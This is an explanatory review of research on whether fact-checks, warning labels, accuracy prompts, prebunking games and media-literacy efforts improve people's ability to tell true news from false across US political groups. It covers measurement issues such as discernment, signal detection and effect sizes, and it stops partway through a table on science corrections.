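# Do fact-checks and media-literacy efforts help people tell real news from fake, and do they work across political groups?

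## What is being tested, and how success is measured

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. Governments, schools, social media platforms and researchers run many programmes to help people recognise both. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a pooled analysis of how people judge headlines, Pfänder and Altay (2025) counted more than 4,000 scientific articles on false news since the 2016 US presidential election. Researchers who study these programmes ask whether they make people better at telling true from false, and whether they do so for people of different politics. Both answers depend heavily on how researchers measure improvement, and some common measures are misleading.

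### Five kinds of effort

The most familiar remedy is the expert fact-check, or correction, which is a published finding, with reasons, that a specific claim is true, false or misleading. In *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020) relied on Snopes, a fact-checking website, to sort false headlines from true ones. One of the false headlines announced that Hillary Clinton had filed for divorce in New York. A platform can act on a fact-check by attaching a warning label, a short notice marking the post as false or disputed.

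Professional fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume of false news, so some platforms hand part of the work to their users. One such system is Community Notes, which X runs and Meta later adopted. If a post about this week's storm shows an old flood photograph, a user who recognises it can write a note giving its date and source. Other users then rate the note, and the system favours notes that people who usually disagree with each other rate as helpful.

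An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether content is true, without naming a particular claim. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) had participants judge the accuracy of one headline unrelated to COVID-19, then asked which COVID-19 stories they would share. Other versions ask people how important it is to them to share only accurate news, or show them a 30-second video.

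Prebunking, also called inoculation, warns people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they encounter it, usually by showing them a weakened example and refuting it. The best-known example is Bad News, a free browser game. Players spend about 15 minutes as a creator of fake news, gathering followers through six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*). The game is meant to help players recognise these techniques elsewhere.

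Media-literacy efforts teach people how to evaluate sources and claims in general. They range from a few tips on a screen to a school course in which pupils learn, for instance, to leave an unfamiliar website and look up who runs it before reading on. These efforts can overlap with accuracy prompts. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, count a short set of literacy tips as an accuracy prompt, so the same tips can be studied under either name.

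### The headline task

Most experiments use an online survey in which participants see a series of published headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers have found false. The headlines are often laid out like Facebook posts, with a picture and an opening sentence. Some participants, chosen at random, go through the intervention first, and the others serve as a control group. In the studies that Pfänder and Altay pooled, the average participant rated about 20 items.

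Results depend heavily on what the survey asks. In March 2020, Pennycook and colleagues showed 853 American adults 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19. One group judged whether each claim was accurate, and the other said whether they would consider sharing the story online. Whether a headline was true had a much larger effect on accuracy judgments (0.66 standard deviations, a unit explained below) than on willingness to share (0.12). For false headlines, 32.4% more people were willing to share them than rated them accurate. Belief and willingness to share are therefore different outcomes, and an intervention can change one without changing the other. Asking both questions in a row is also a problem, because a question about accuracy is itself an accuracy prompt. Mosleh and colleagues excluded several of their own earlier studies from their analysis for this reason.

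Saying you would share a story is different from sharing it. Mosleh and colleagues asked 993 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, whether they would share certain political headlines, then compared their answers with how often the same headlines had appeared on Twitter. The correlation was about 0.45, and a headline that about 20 percentage points more respondents said they would share had roughly ten times as many real shares. This is decent support for using surveys to learn which headlines spread. But as Mosleh and colleagues note, it does not establish that the people who say they would share a story go on to do so, or that an intervention that lowers stated willingness to share will lower real sharing.

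A weakness of studies of real sharing is that they often classify the website instead of the claim. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* checked the links in users' tweets against a list of 608 sources known for publishing false stories. This method counts an accurate article from a listed site as false news and misses false claims typed without a link.

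### Discernment, sensitivity and bias

Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend measuring discernment, the gap between how people rate true items and how they rate false ones. They argue against relying on the simplest score, the number of falsehoods people believe, because a person who believes nothing would get a perfect score. Someone who accepts 9 of 15 true headlines and 3 of 15 false ones has a discernment of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

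This is a real improvement, but the gap can also grow when judgement has not improved. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements, explains why. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static.

Suppose a reader finds each headline plausible to some degree. True headlines tend to seem more plausible than false ones, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves with different centres. The reader picks a cut-off and accepts every headline above it. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the curves' centres, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread around their average). Response bias (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres.

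Researchers recover both numbers from the shares of items that people accept. They first turn each share into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

d' = z(share of true items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of true items accepted) + z(share of false items accepted)]

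A d' of 0 means a person cannot tell true from false. A positive c means the person leans towards doubt, and a negative c means they lean towards belief. (Some studies treat falsehoods as the thing to detect, which reverses the sign of c.) When participants answer on a rating scale, analysts can split the ratings into acceptance and rejection. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), a registered plan for re-analysing this literature, treats 3 and 4 on a four-point scale as acceptance and drops the middle answer on scales that have one.

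Now take two invented training programmes:

| | True items accepted | False items accepted | Gap | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A, before | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| Programme A, after | 74% | 44% | 30 points | 0.79 | −0.25 |
| Programme B, before | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Programme B, after | 70% | 25% | 45 points | 1.20 | 0.08 |

For Programme A before training, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(80%) is 0.84, so d' is 0.80. Afterwards the z-scores are 0.64 and −0.15, and d' is 0.79. The gap between acceptance rates for true and false items has doubled, but people are only more doubtful, not better at telling true from false. The gap was small at first because they accepted nearly everything, which left little room for a difference. When their cut-off for accepting an item moved towards the middle, the same ability produced a larger gap. Programme B also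 widens the gap by 15 points, but people reject more falsehoods while accepting just as many true items, and d' rises by half.

The difference matters outside the laboratory because, as Guay and colleagues stress, true news is far more common than false. If 95 of the 100 posts in a feed are true, a reader would believe about two fewer false posts and about 20 fewer true ones after Programme A.

Many studies use scales with several points, which let the analyst plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. On a seven-point scale, the analyst first counts only 7s as acceptance, then 6s and 7s, and so on. At each step, the analyst plots the share of false items accepted along the bottom and the share of true items accepted up the side. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line, and better judgement bows the curve towards the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) runs from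 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. If the two bell curves have equal spread, the first three rows of the table lie on practically the same ROC curve, with an area of about 0.71, and the last row lies on a higher one, with an area of about 0.80. Unlike d', AUC does not require equal spread.

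The gap in average ratings can more than double because of how people use the rating scale, even when their ability to tell true news from false is unchanged. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) kept the two bell curves exactly one standard deviation apart and changed only how imaginary raters used a seven-point scale. The gap was 1.00 for raters who spread their answers over the whole scale and 2.18 for those who answered mostly with 1s and 7s. AUC varied by only 0.019 across the patterns they tried. Higham compares this to marking essays after moving from Canada to Britain, where typical marks are lower. He re-marked a batch downwards without thinking any worse of the essays.

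Results based on the simple gap can still be right. Pfänder and Altay had to use average ratings for most of their studies, but where they had the raw answers, d' and c supported the same main findings. However, they were studying how well people judge news in general, and the simple gap is more likely to mislead when an intervention may itself move the cut-off. Researchers still dispute whether prebunking games improve judgement or mostly spread doubt, partly because of how studies score the answers.

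### Effect sizes, and what "works across parties" means

Studies use different scales, so researchers often report effect sizes in standard deviations, usually as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If discernment scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and training raises the average from 0.40 to 0.44, then d is 0.2. If scores are bell-shaped, a d of 0.2 means the average trained person scores higher than about 58% of untrained people, and a d of 0.5 means higher than about 69%. The measure d' is also in standard deviations, but it compares true items with false ones, while Cohen's d can compare any two averages, such as those of trained and untrained people.

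An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally called "small". A statistically significant effect can still be tiny, because a big enough sample makes almost any difference significant. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, give the example of a correlation of 0.0043, which is significant by the usual test with 212,014 observations. Percentages can also be misread. Pennycook and Rand report that accuracy prompts cut people's willingness to share false headlines by 10%, which is a drop from about 0.34 to 0.31 on their scale from 0 to 1.

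Saying that an intervention works across party lines can mean that it helps members of both parties, or that it helps them equally. If d' rises by 0.4 among Democrats and by 0.1 among Republicans, the intervention helps both but not equally, a difference called partisan moderation. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reports some evidence of partisan moderation for accuracy prompts. The prompts had a positive effect overall but a weaker one among Republicans, though this difference was robust only in Mechanical Turk samples and not in more representative ones.

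It is also much harder to test whether the parties benefit equally than whether people benefit overall. When a sample is split evenly between two parties, the margin of error on the difference between their effects is twice the margin on the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many people. A modest study that finds "no significant difference between parties" is therefore weak evidence that they benefit equally. A significant result among Democrats and a non-significant one among Republicans also doesn't establish that the effects differ.

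People may also set a lower cut-off for believing headlines that favour their own side than for those that favour the other. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, call this myside bias and measure it separately from sensitivity. In principle, an intervention could raise sensitivity (d') equally in both parties without changing this bias.

### How the choice of headlines can build in a result

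The mix of true and false items can decide whether a programme looks successful. Seabrooke and colleagues reused the materials of an earlier Indian study, which showed participants two true and six false headlines at a time. If Programme A is tested with that mix and scored by the percentage of correct answers, its result rises from 39% to 61%. With six true headlines and two false ones, the result falls from 76% to 70%, although the people and their judgement are the same in both tests. Very short tests are also crude. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* used only two false items, so a participant's score on falsehoods could only be 0, 50 or 100%.

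Results also depend on how hard the headlines are to judge. Most studies take their false items from fact-checking sites and their true ones from mainstream outlets, and some of those falsehoods may be unusually easy to spot. Pfänder and Altay found three papers that instead used headlines collected automatically as outlets published them. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing too much, whereas participants in the wider literature leaned slightly towards doubt. Very famous true stories can also be too easy: if nearly everyone already gives them the top rating, no intervention can raise their ratings further. When a study uses different headlines before and after training, half the participants should see the two sets in reverse order, so that an easier second set isn't mistaken for learning.

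When comparing parties, the most important choice is probably how many false headlines favour each side. One set that Mosleh and colleagues drew on had 24 false headlines favouring Republicans and 12 favouring Democrats. They did not use it to compare the parties. If someone did, and members of both parties accepted 50% of the false headlines favouring their own side and 30% of those favouring the other, Republicans would accept 43% of all the false headlines and Democrats 37%, even though both groups were equally partisan in their judgements. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* avoided this problem by using four true and four false headlines favouring each party. A balanced set can show whether two groups judge comparable material alike, but not which group meets more falsehoods in daily life, because the falsehoods in circulation may not be balanced.

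## How well people judge news unaided, and why partisans disagree

In studies, most people can tell true headlines from false ones fairly well without help. Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 research articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, though 88% of them lived in the United States or Europe. On average, participants rated true news as more accurate than fact-checked false news by 1.12 standard deviations. This is a large difference, and 298 of the 303 estimates were in the same direction. Among the 42,074 participants whose individual answers were available, about 80% gave true items a higher average rating than false ones, and 12% did the reverse.

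People made slightly bigger mistakes about true news than about false news. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave true items an average rating of 0.60, which is 0.40 too low, and false items 0.36, which is 0.36 too high. Pfänder and Altay call this a scepticism bias and put it at 0.32 standard deviations. They suggest that interventions may have more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news.

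The evidence that people lean towards doubt is much weaker than the evidence that they can tell true news from false. The lean reversed in the three papers that collected headlines automatically. It was also more than twice as large in studies that showed a picture and an opening sentence as in those that showed only a text headline (0.56 against 0.23), so some of it may be distrust of anything that looks like a Facebook post. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) found no overall lean in American data. Participants correctly judged 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones, with some studies showing a lean towards doubt and others towards belief.

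People also seem able to tell true claims from falsehoods written by AI. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested Americans on false claims written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Without any training, participants ranked a true claim above a false one about 76% of the time. All these figures probably overstate how well people judge news in everyday life, because a survey that asks about accuracy makes people think about it.

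### Who judges better, and which headlines people favour

Sultan and colleagues pooled 256,337 individual judgements by 11,561 people in 31 US experiments, excluding political independents, and used signal detection theory to separate ability from bias. Older people were better at telling true from false, as were people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Both groups were also biased towards calling headlines false. The age result is surprising because older adults share more false news online, but the older adults who join online studies may be unusually comfortable with the internet.

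Formal education had no clear relationship with the ability to tell true headlines from false ones once the analysis accounted for the other factors. Familiarity was strongly related to bias. In the six experiments that measured familiarity, people were much more likely to call a headline true if they recognised it, whether or not it was true.

People were also more likely to believe congenial headlines, meaning those that favour their own political side. However, they were about equally good at telling true from false among congenial and uncongenial headlines. This combination can sound contradictory, so consider a reader with a sensitivity (d') of 1 who sets a lower cut-off for congenial news:

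| | True items accepted | False items accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial headlines (c = −0.3) | 79% | 42% | 1.0 |
| Uncongenial headlines (c = 0.3) | 58% | 21% | 1.0 |

The reader believes twice as many falsehoods from their own side, yet has the same ability in both rows. Pfänder and Altay found a similar pattern in the 31 samples that tested it. People showed no significant lean toward belief or doubt when news suited their politics, but considerable doubt when it didn't. Their main partisan error was therefore rejecting true stories that suited the other side.

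Researchers disagree about how much a headline's politics affects people's judgments compared with its truth. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes an experiment that contradicted a 2021 review, which had found that truth had more than four times the influence of politics. In the newer experiment, according to PsyPost's *Troubling study shows politics can trump truth to a surprising degree*, political fit influenced participants more than accuracy did, at every level of education and analytical ability. There may be no general answer, because the choice of headlines affects the result. Truth will look more influential if the false headlines are absurd, as will politics if the headlines are fiercely partisan.

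Sultan and colleagues also found that analytic thinkers favoured headlines that suited their politics more than other people did, even though they were better at telling true from false. They may use their skill to rationalise what they would like to believe, or they may be quicker to see which side a headline supports. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect was small. Earlier studies with large, representative samples had not found it.

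### Four explanations

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts for partisans |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | People could tell, but aren't thinking about accuracy | More thought improves judgement of both sides' news |
| Motivated reasoning | People protect their side | A lower cut-off for congenial news, which shrinks when accuracy pays |
| Lack of knowledge or skill | People don't know the facts or how to check them | Groups with different news diets make different errors, and trying harder helps little |
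| Overconfidence | People trust their own judgement too much | The most confident people are the most biased |

These explanations can all be partly right, though they are often presented as rivals. Gawronski, Ng and Luke point out in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation* that sensitivity and bias are mathematically independent, so shallow thinking could lower a person's sensitivity while loyalty shifts their cut-off.

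Gawronski and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 2,423 people, using political statements with no source attached. Participants could distinguish true statements from false ones to a considerable extent, but truth had little influence on which ones they chose to share. This fits the inattention account, as does the finding that people who reflected more on the statements had higher truth sensitivity. But partisan bias was strong even when the question was about accuracy, so inattention cannot be the whole explanation. Partisan bias was also a stronger and more reliable predictor of falling for misinformation than truth sensitivity was. (Experiments that remind people to think about accuracy test the inattention account more directly, and a later section covers them.)

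A lower cut-off for believing news that suits one's politics does not prove motivated reasoning. A Democrat who has read many true stories about Republican misconduct has some reason to find the next one plausible, as does a Republican who has read many about Democrats. To separate loyalty from knowledge, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, in effect gave people a political identity at random. Participants took a sham personality test that assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* They then judged statements that flattered one country or the other, such as a claim that Spain had won more Nobel Prizes.

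The teams did not differ in prior knowledge, yet across two experiments with 1,411 people, participants set a lower cut-off for accepting statements that favoured their own team. This is good evidence that loyalty alone can produce the bias. It is weaker evidence of how much of the bias among real Democrats and Republicans comes from loyalty, because their attachments are far stronger and their knowledge does differ.

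Another test is to pay people for accuracy, since those who are protecting their side should do so less when it loses them money. Four experiments with 3,364 Americans used the evenly balanced headlines described earlier and offered some participants up to a dollar for judging them correctly. In the first experiment, payment raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16 and cut partisan bias by 31%. Most of the change came from true headlines that favoured the other side, of which unpaid participants accepted 38% and paid participants 52%. Paying people to predict which headlines their own party would like lowered discernment instead.

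To check whether paid participants were just guessing what fact-checkers would say, the fourth experiment included a group who received no bonus but read that most people value accuracy and were told to expect feedback on their answers. They accepted 44% of true headlines that favored the other side, against 35% in the control group, though their overall discernment did not significantly improve. So motivation explains at least part of the resistance to such headlines. Paying people for accuracy, however, did not significantly change their belief in false headlines in the pooled data, as one would expect if people who believe a falsehood mostly lack the knowledge to reject it.

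Dislike of the other party seems to matter less than one might think, and people can evidently favour their own side's news without it. In *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024) improved people's feelings about opposing partisans and found no measurable effect on their willingness to share true or false news.

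The evidence on overconfidence depends on how researchers measure it. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* (Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues, 2023) summarises work by Lyons and colleagues, who asked Americans how good they were at recognising made-up news compared with other people. Three in four overestimated themselves, and the worst performers overestimated themselves the most. People who overestimated themselves also visited low-quality websites more often.

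Dobbs and colleagues asked 500 people to judge 140 headlines and state their confidence in each answer. Participants were usually less sure when they were wrong. On an index of this self-insight, where 1 is ideal given a person's ability, the average was 0.86, with no significant difference between the parties. People can have this self-insight and still be overconfident, because someone can sense that a particular answer is a guess and still think they are better than most people. The headlines were also fairly easy (participants got about 80% right), and overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty. Gawronski and colleagues found more partisan bias among more confident people, but this correlation can't show whether confidence causes the bias.

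### Do Republicans and Democrats differ?

In US studies, Republicans are on average worse than Democrats at telling true headlines from false ones. Sultan and colleagues estimate the difference in sensitivity, a measure of this ability, at 0.42, against an average of 1.19. Among people with no bias towards calling headlines true or false, Democrats would judge roughly six or seven more headlines per hundred correctly. Republicans were also slightly more inclined to call headlines true. The difference between recruitment sites was larger than the party difference, with participants from Mechanical Turk outscoring those from Lucid, another survey marketplace, by 0.60 on the same measure.

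One reason for the gap is the supply of falsehoods. Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021) describes a study by Garrett and Bond, who followed 1,204 Americans for six months in 2019 and tested them every two weeks on 20 viral political stories, half of them false. Both sides made errors that suited them, but more of the false stories favoured conservatives, so conservatives were more often wrong. Party supporters also behave differently on X. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) reports that users flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones, a result discussed in a later section.

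In *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, Clemm von Hohenberg (2023) tried to reproduce the real supply of news by sampling items at random instead of choosing headlines by hand. The study drew 80 political items from about 775,000 Google News articles and 710 items that fact-checkers had reviewed, then showed eight to each of 1,393 Americans. On a scale from 0 to 6, extremely liberal participants rated true items 1.13 points above false ones, and extremely conservative participants rated them 0.60 points above. But liberals' beliefs depended more on whether an item suited their politics. Both differences between liberals and conservatives tended to disappear when Clemm von Hohenberg reanalysed politically balanced subsets.

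Lopsided headline sets are unlikely to explain all of the asymmetry, because it also appears in other balanced tests. Dobbs and colleagues used a set of false headlines in which 54 of 70 favoured Republicans, then repeated the analysis with 16 true and 16 false headlines favouring each party. Democrats still did better, particularly on headlines that favoured Republicans. Strong Republicans did worse than weak ones, while strong Democrats did better than weak ones. The estimate by Sultan and colleagues also takes into account whether each headline suited the reader's politics.

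Even with a balanced set of headlines, the measured difference between parties can depend on which headlines researchers choose. Clemm von Hohenberg repeatedly drew 16 headlines at random from a balanced set of 24 used in an earlier experiment, in which Clinton supporters had been more discerning than Trump supporters. Democrats were significantly better in only 49% of the draws. Scores based on 16 headlines are noisier than scores based on 24, which probably explains some of the lost significance, but a difference that depends so much on the selection is a poor basis for strong claims about either party's abilities. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of online workers who judged political statements, found no significant difference by declared party, although workers who supported a wall on the southern US border were less discerning than those who opposed it.

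Motivation may explain part of what remains. In the pooled data from the payment experiments, unpaid conservatives scored 9.3 out of 16, paid conservatives 10.1, and unpaid liberals 10.9. Paying only the conservatives therefore closes about half of the gap. But payment helped liberals too, and the reported effect sizes suggest that the gap shrinks by only about a fifth when both groups are paid. The experiments did not establish that payment improved conservatives' discernment more than liberals'.

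Trust in the media is another possible explanation, though which outlets people trust may explain more than how much they trust journalism in general. Conservatives in Clemm von Hohenberg's study trusted the media less overall, but accounting for this barely changed the difference in discernment. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* instead measured trust in particular outlets. Americans who trusted conservative outlets held more misperceptions about COVID-19, and those who trusted liberal-leaning ones held fewer. Once the analysis included both kinds of trust, being conservative no longer predicted misperceptions. However, a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the outlets misinformed their audiences or attracted people who already held those beliefs.

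## Survey experiments on fact-checks and warning labels

Fact-checks should help if people believe falsehoods partly because they lack the facts, but for several years many researchers feared that fact-checks would strengthen false beliefs. The fear came largely from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), which described a "backfire effect". American students read a mock news article in which remarks by President George W. Bush implied that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some students also read a correction based on the official US report, which had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction believed more strongly that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who did not.

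Wood and Porter looked for the same effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, including polarised topics where backfire seemed most likely. They found no correction that caused backfire.

Another worry is that a correction might spread a rumour to people who had never heard it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested this by showing people corrections without the original falsehood. When participants had little reason to doubt the correction, it reduced their reliance on the false claim (d = 0.47). When they had reason to be sceptical, it made no significant difference on rating scales (d = 0.06), and the data favoured no effect over backfire by about nine to one. A distrusted correction may therefore fail, but it probably does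 not often increase reliance on the false claim.

In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Two of the fact-checks were tested in all four countries. Some participants saw a false claim, others saw the claim followed by a fact-check, and a control group saw neither. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, or about 15% of the scale's range. Seeing a false claim alone raised belief by less than 0.07 points. People who saw both a false claim and its correction therefore believed the claim less than people who had seen neither.

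This is strong evidence that people accept corrections, but accepting corrections is narrower than discernment. A fact-check tells people whether one claim is true. Believing it is a sensible use of evidence, but doesn't show that they would judge the next claim any better.

### Warning labels and people who distrust fact-checkers

Unlike a full fact-check, a warning label usually gives a verdict without the reasons. Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed the research and concluded that labels generally reduce belief in false posts and their spread, across party lines. The size of the benefit depends on the label's design and the content it marks.

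Americans on the right trust fact-checkers less than those on the left do, which raises the concern that warning labels won't work on them. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a summary of later work by Martel and Rand, the party gap in trust is wider among people who know more about news and score higher on analytic thinking. The distrust is therefore unlikely to come simply from not knowing what fact-checkers do.

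Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, tested the objection that labels don't work on people who distrust fact-checkers. They ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Participants saw 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false. Some participants saw warning labels on most of the false headlines, while the control group saw no labels. Ten experiments asked about the headlines' accuracy, and eleven asked about sharing them.

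| Reduction compared with the control group | Belief in false headlines | Willingness to share them |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, on average | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| Participants who trusted fact-checkers least | 12.9% | 16.7% |

These are proportional reductions. If 30% of the control group believed a false headline, a label would lower that to about 22% on average and about 26% among the most distrustful. People with high trust must respond more than the average, because the average includes the distrustful. The evidence that trust matters is stronger for belief than for sharing. An earlier version of the analysis, Martel's *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, found no evidence that trust changed the effect on sharing.

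People might heed a fact-checker they claim not to trust for several reasons. Some Republicans may express distrust mainly out of loyalty to leaders who attack fact-checkers. Others may think fact-checkers are competent but choose their targets unfairly, so a label on a particular story could still persuade them. The label may also just prompt people to look more closely at a headline they could have recognised as false anyway. If that is the main reason, the source of the warning shouldn't matter much. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) reports mixed evidence on this, although one experiment it reviews found that labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels from other sources.

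### Unlabelled falsehoods and mislabelled truths

When only some falsehoods carry labels, readers may take a missing label as a sign that a story has passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, show that this inference follows from ordinary probability. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a 50% chance of being true. The reader also believes that fact-checkers review 75% of headlines and label every falsehood they review. A true headline will never have a label, and a false one will lack a label 25% of the time, so:

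P(true, given no label) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8

The reader should now be 80% confident that the headline is true. If fact-checkers review only 5% of headlines, that figure falls to 51%. If they review 75% but also label the true headlines they have checked, a missing label means only that nobody has checked the headline, so the reader's estimate stays at 50%.

In their first experiment, 5,271 people rated 24 headlines, and one group saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Ratings of untagged headlines rose slightly, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. Because both rose by about the same amount, the tag seems to have shifted people's response bias, making them slightly more inclined to believe any untagged headline,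 with little change in their ability to tell true ones from false.

The effects were larger in a second experiment, with 1,568 people who were willing to share political content. This time, three-quarters of the false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp. Participants who saw the stamps would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in the control group. Averaged over all the false headlines, willingness to share still fell, from 29.8% to about 21%.

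If unlabelled falsehoods always gained this much, labels would do more harm than good once they covered fewer than about a third of falsehoods. That is probably too pessimistic, because the experimenters told participants that 75% of the headlines had been fact-checked, and the calculation above suggests that the effect should be much smaller when people know that checks are rare. Adding "TRUE" stamps to verified headlines slightly reversed the effect, but platforms would then have to pay for checks on true news as well.

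Labels can also be wrong, and warnings can weaken people's memory of accurate information. In research on eyewitness memory published in 2007, Echterhoff and colleagues found that people who were warned that an account of an event contained misinformation were less likely to recognise details the account had got right. They called this the "tainted truth effect". It also occurs with political news, though weakly and not on every measure. People who watch speeches in Congress and then read an accurate summary remember somewhat less if they are wrongly warned that the summary contained errors, but they still remember more than people who read only a vague summary. Warnings that name no particular claim can also lower belief in true headlines as well as false ones, as a later section on media-literacy tips discusses.

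### What remains after a correction

People can accept a correction and still reason from the false claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a well-known 1990s experiment by Johnson and Seifert, participants read a series of bulletins about a warehouse fire. An early bulletin mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one reported that the cupboard had been empty. When asked what could have caused the smoke, many participants still mentioned the paint, even though they remembered the correction.

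People may keep relying on misinformation after a correction because the correction removes the cause from the story and leaves a gap. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* tested this by varying whether a correction referred directly to the false detail and whether it offered another explanation. Compared with no correction, direct corrections led to about 2.5 fewer references to the misinformation when they included an alternative explanation and about 1.9 fewer when they didn't. A vague correction worked as well as a direct one if it came with an alternative, but had no effect without one.

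Presentation seems to matter less than content. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* reports four experiments in which it made little difference whether a correction began with the myth or the fact. Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020), in *You don't have to tell a story!*, likewise found no advantage in narrative corrections.

An average can also hide misinformation's continued influence after a correction. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* describes an experiment in which people read a false article about a hospital and then a correction. On average, the article had no remaining influence on their impression of the hospital. But this was because corrected negative articles kept some of their influence (0.82 points), while corrected positive articles had a similar influence in the opposite direction (−0.80). A correction may therefore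 not fully repair the damage from a false accusation.

The evidence on how long the effects of corrections last is mixed. In Porter and Wood's four countries, most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions* (Carey and colleagues, 2022) tested fact-checks in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs at first, particularly among the people most inclined to hold them, but the gains had disappeared by later rounds of the survey, even when people had seen fact-checks repeatedly. A plausible reason is that people kept encountering claims about the pandemic from other sources, though the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

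Corrections also change beliefs about facts much more than they change political attitudes. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood, 2020) tested fact-checks of claims that Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how people felt about Trump. This needn't mean that the supporters were irrational, since someone who prefers a candidate's policies can learn that one statistic was wrong and have no good reason to switch sides. It does mean that more accurate beliefs are a poor guide to election results.

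### The dispute over science corrections

*A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion about fact-checks. It pooled 205 effects from 60,861 people and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful (d = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). After Chan and Albarracín corrected some coding errors, the updated data, with 245 effects, gave d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). Hu, Lu and Yang re-ran the original analysis in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* and reproduced its main results, so the dispute over the conclusion is not about the calculations.

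Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) object in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that Chan and Albarracín's average combines two different effects. The correction effect compares people who saw misinformation and a correction with people who saw only the misinformation. The persistence effect compares people who saw both with people who never saw the misinformation, so it measures the damage that remains after a correction. Chan and Albarracín counted the correction effect as positive and the persistence effect as negative, then pooled them.

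To see what this does, suppose that belief in a false claim averages 20 out of 100 among people who never saw it and 80 among people who did:

| Belief after the correction | Correction effect | Persistence effect | Average of the two, with persistence as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (no change) | 0 | 60 | −30 |
| 50 (half the damage undone) | 30 | 30 | 0 |
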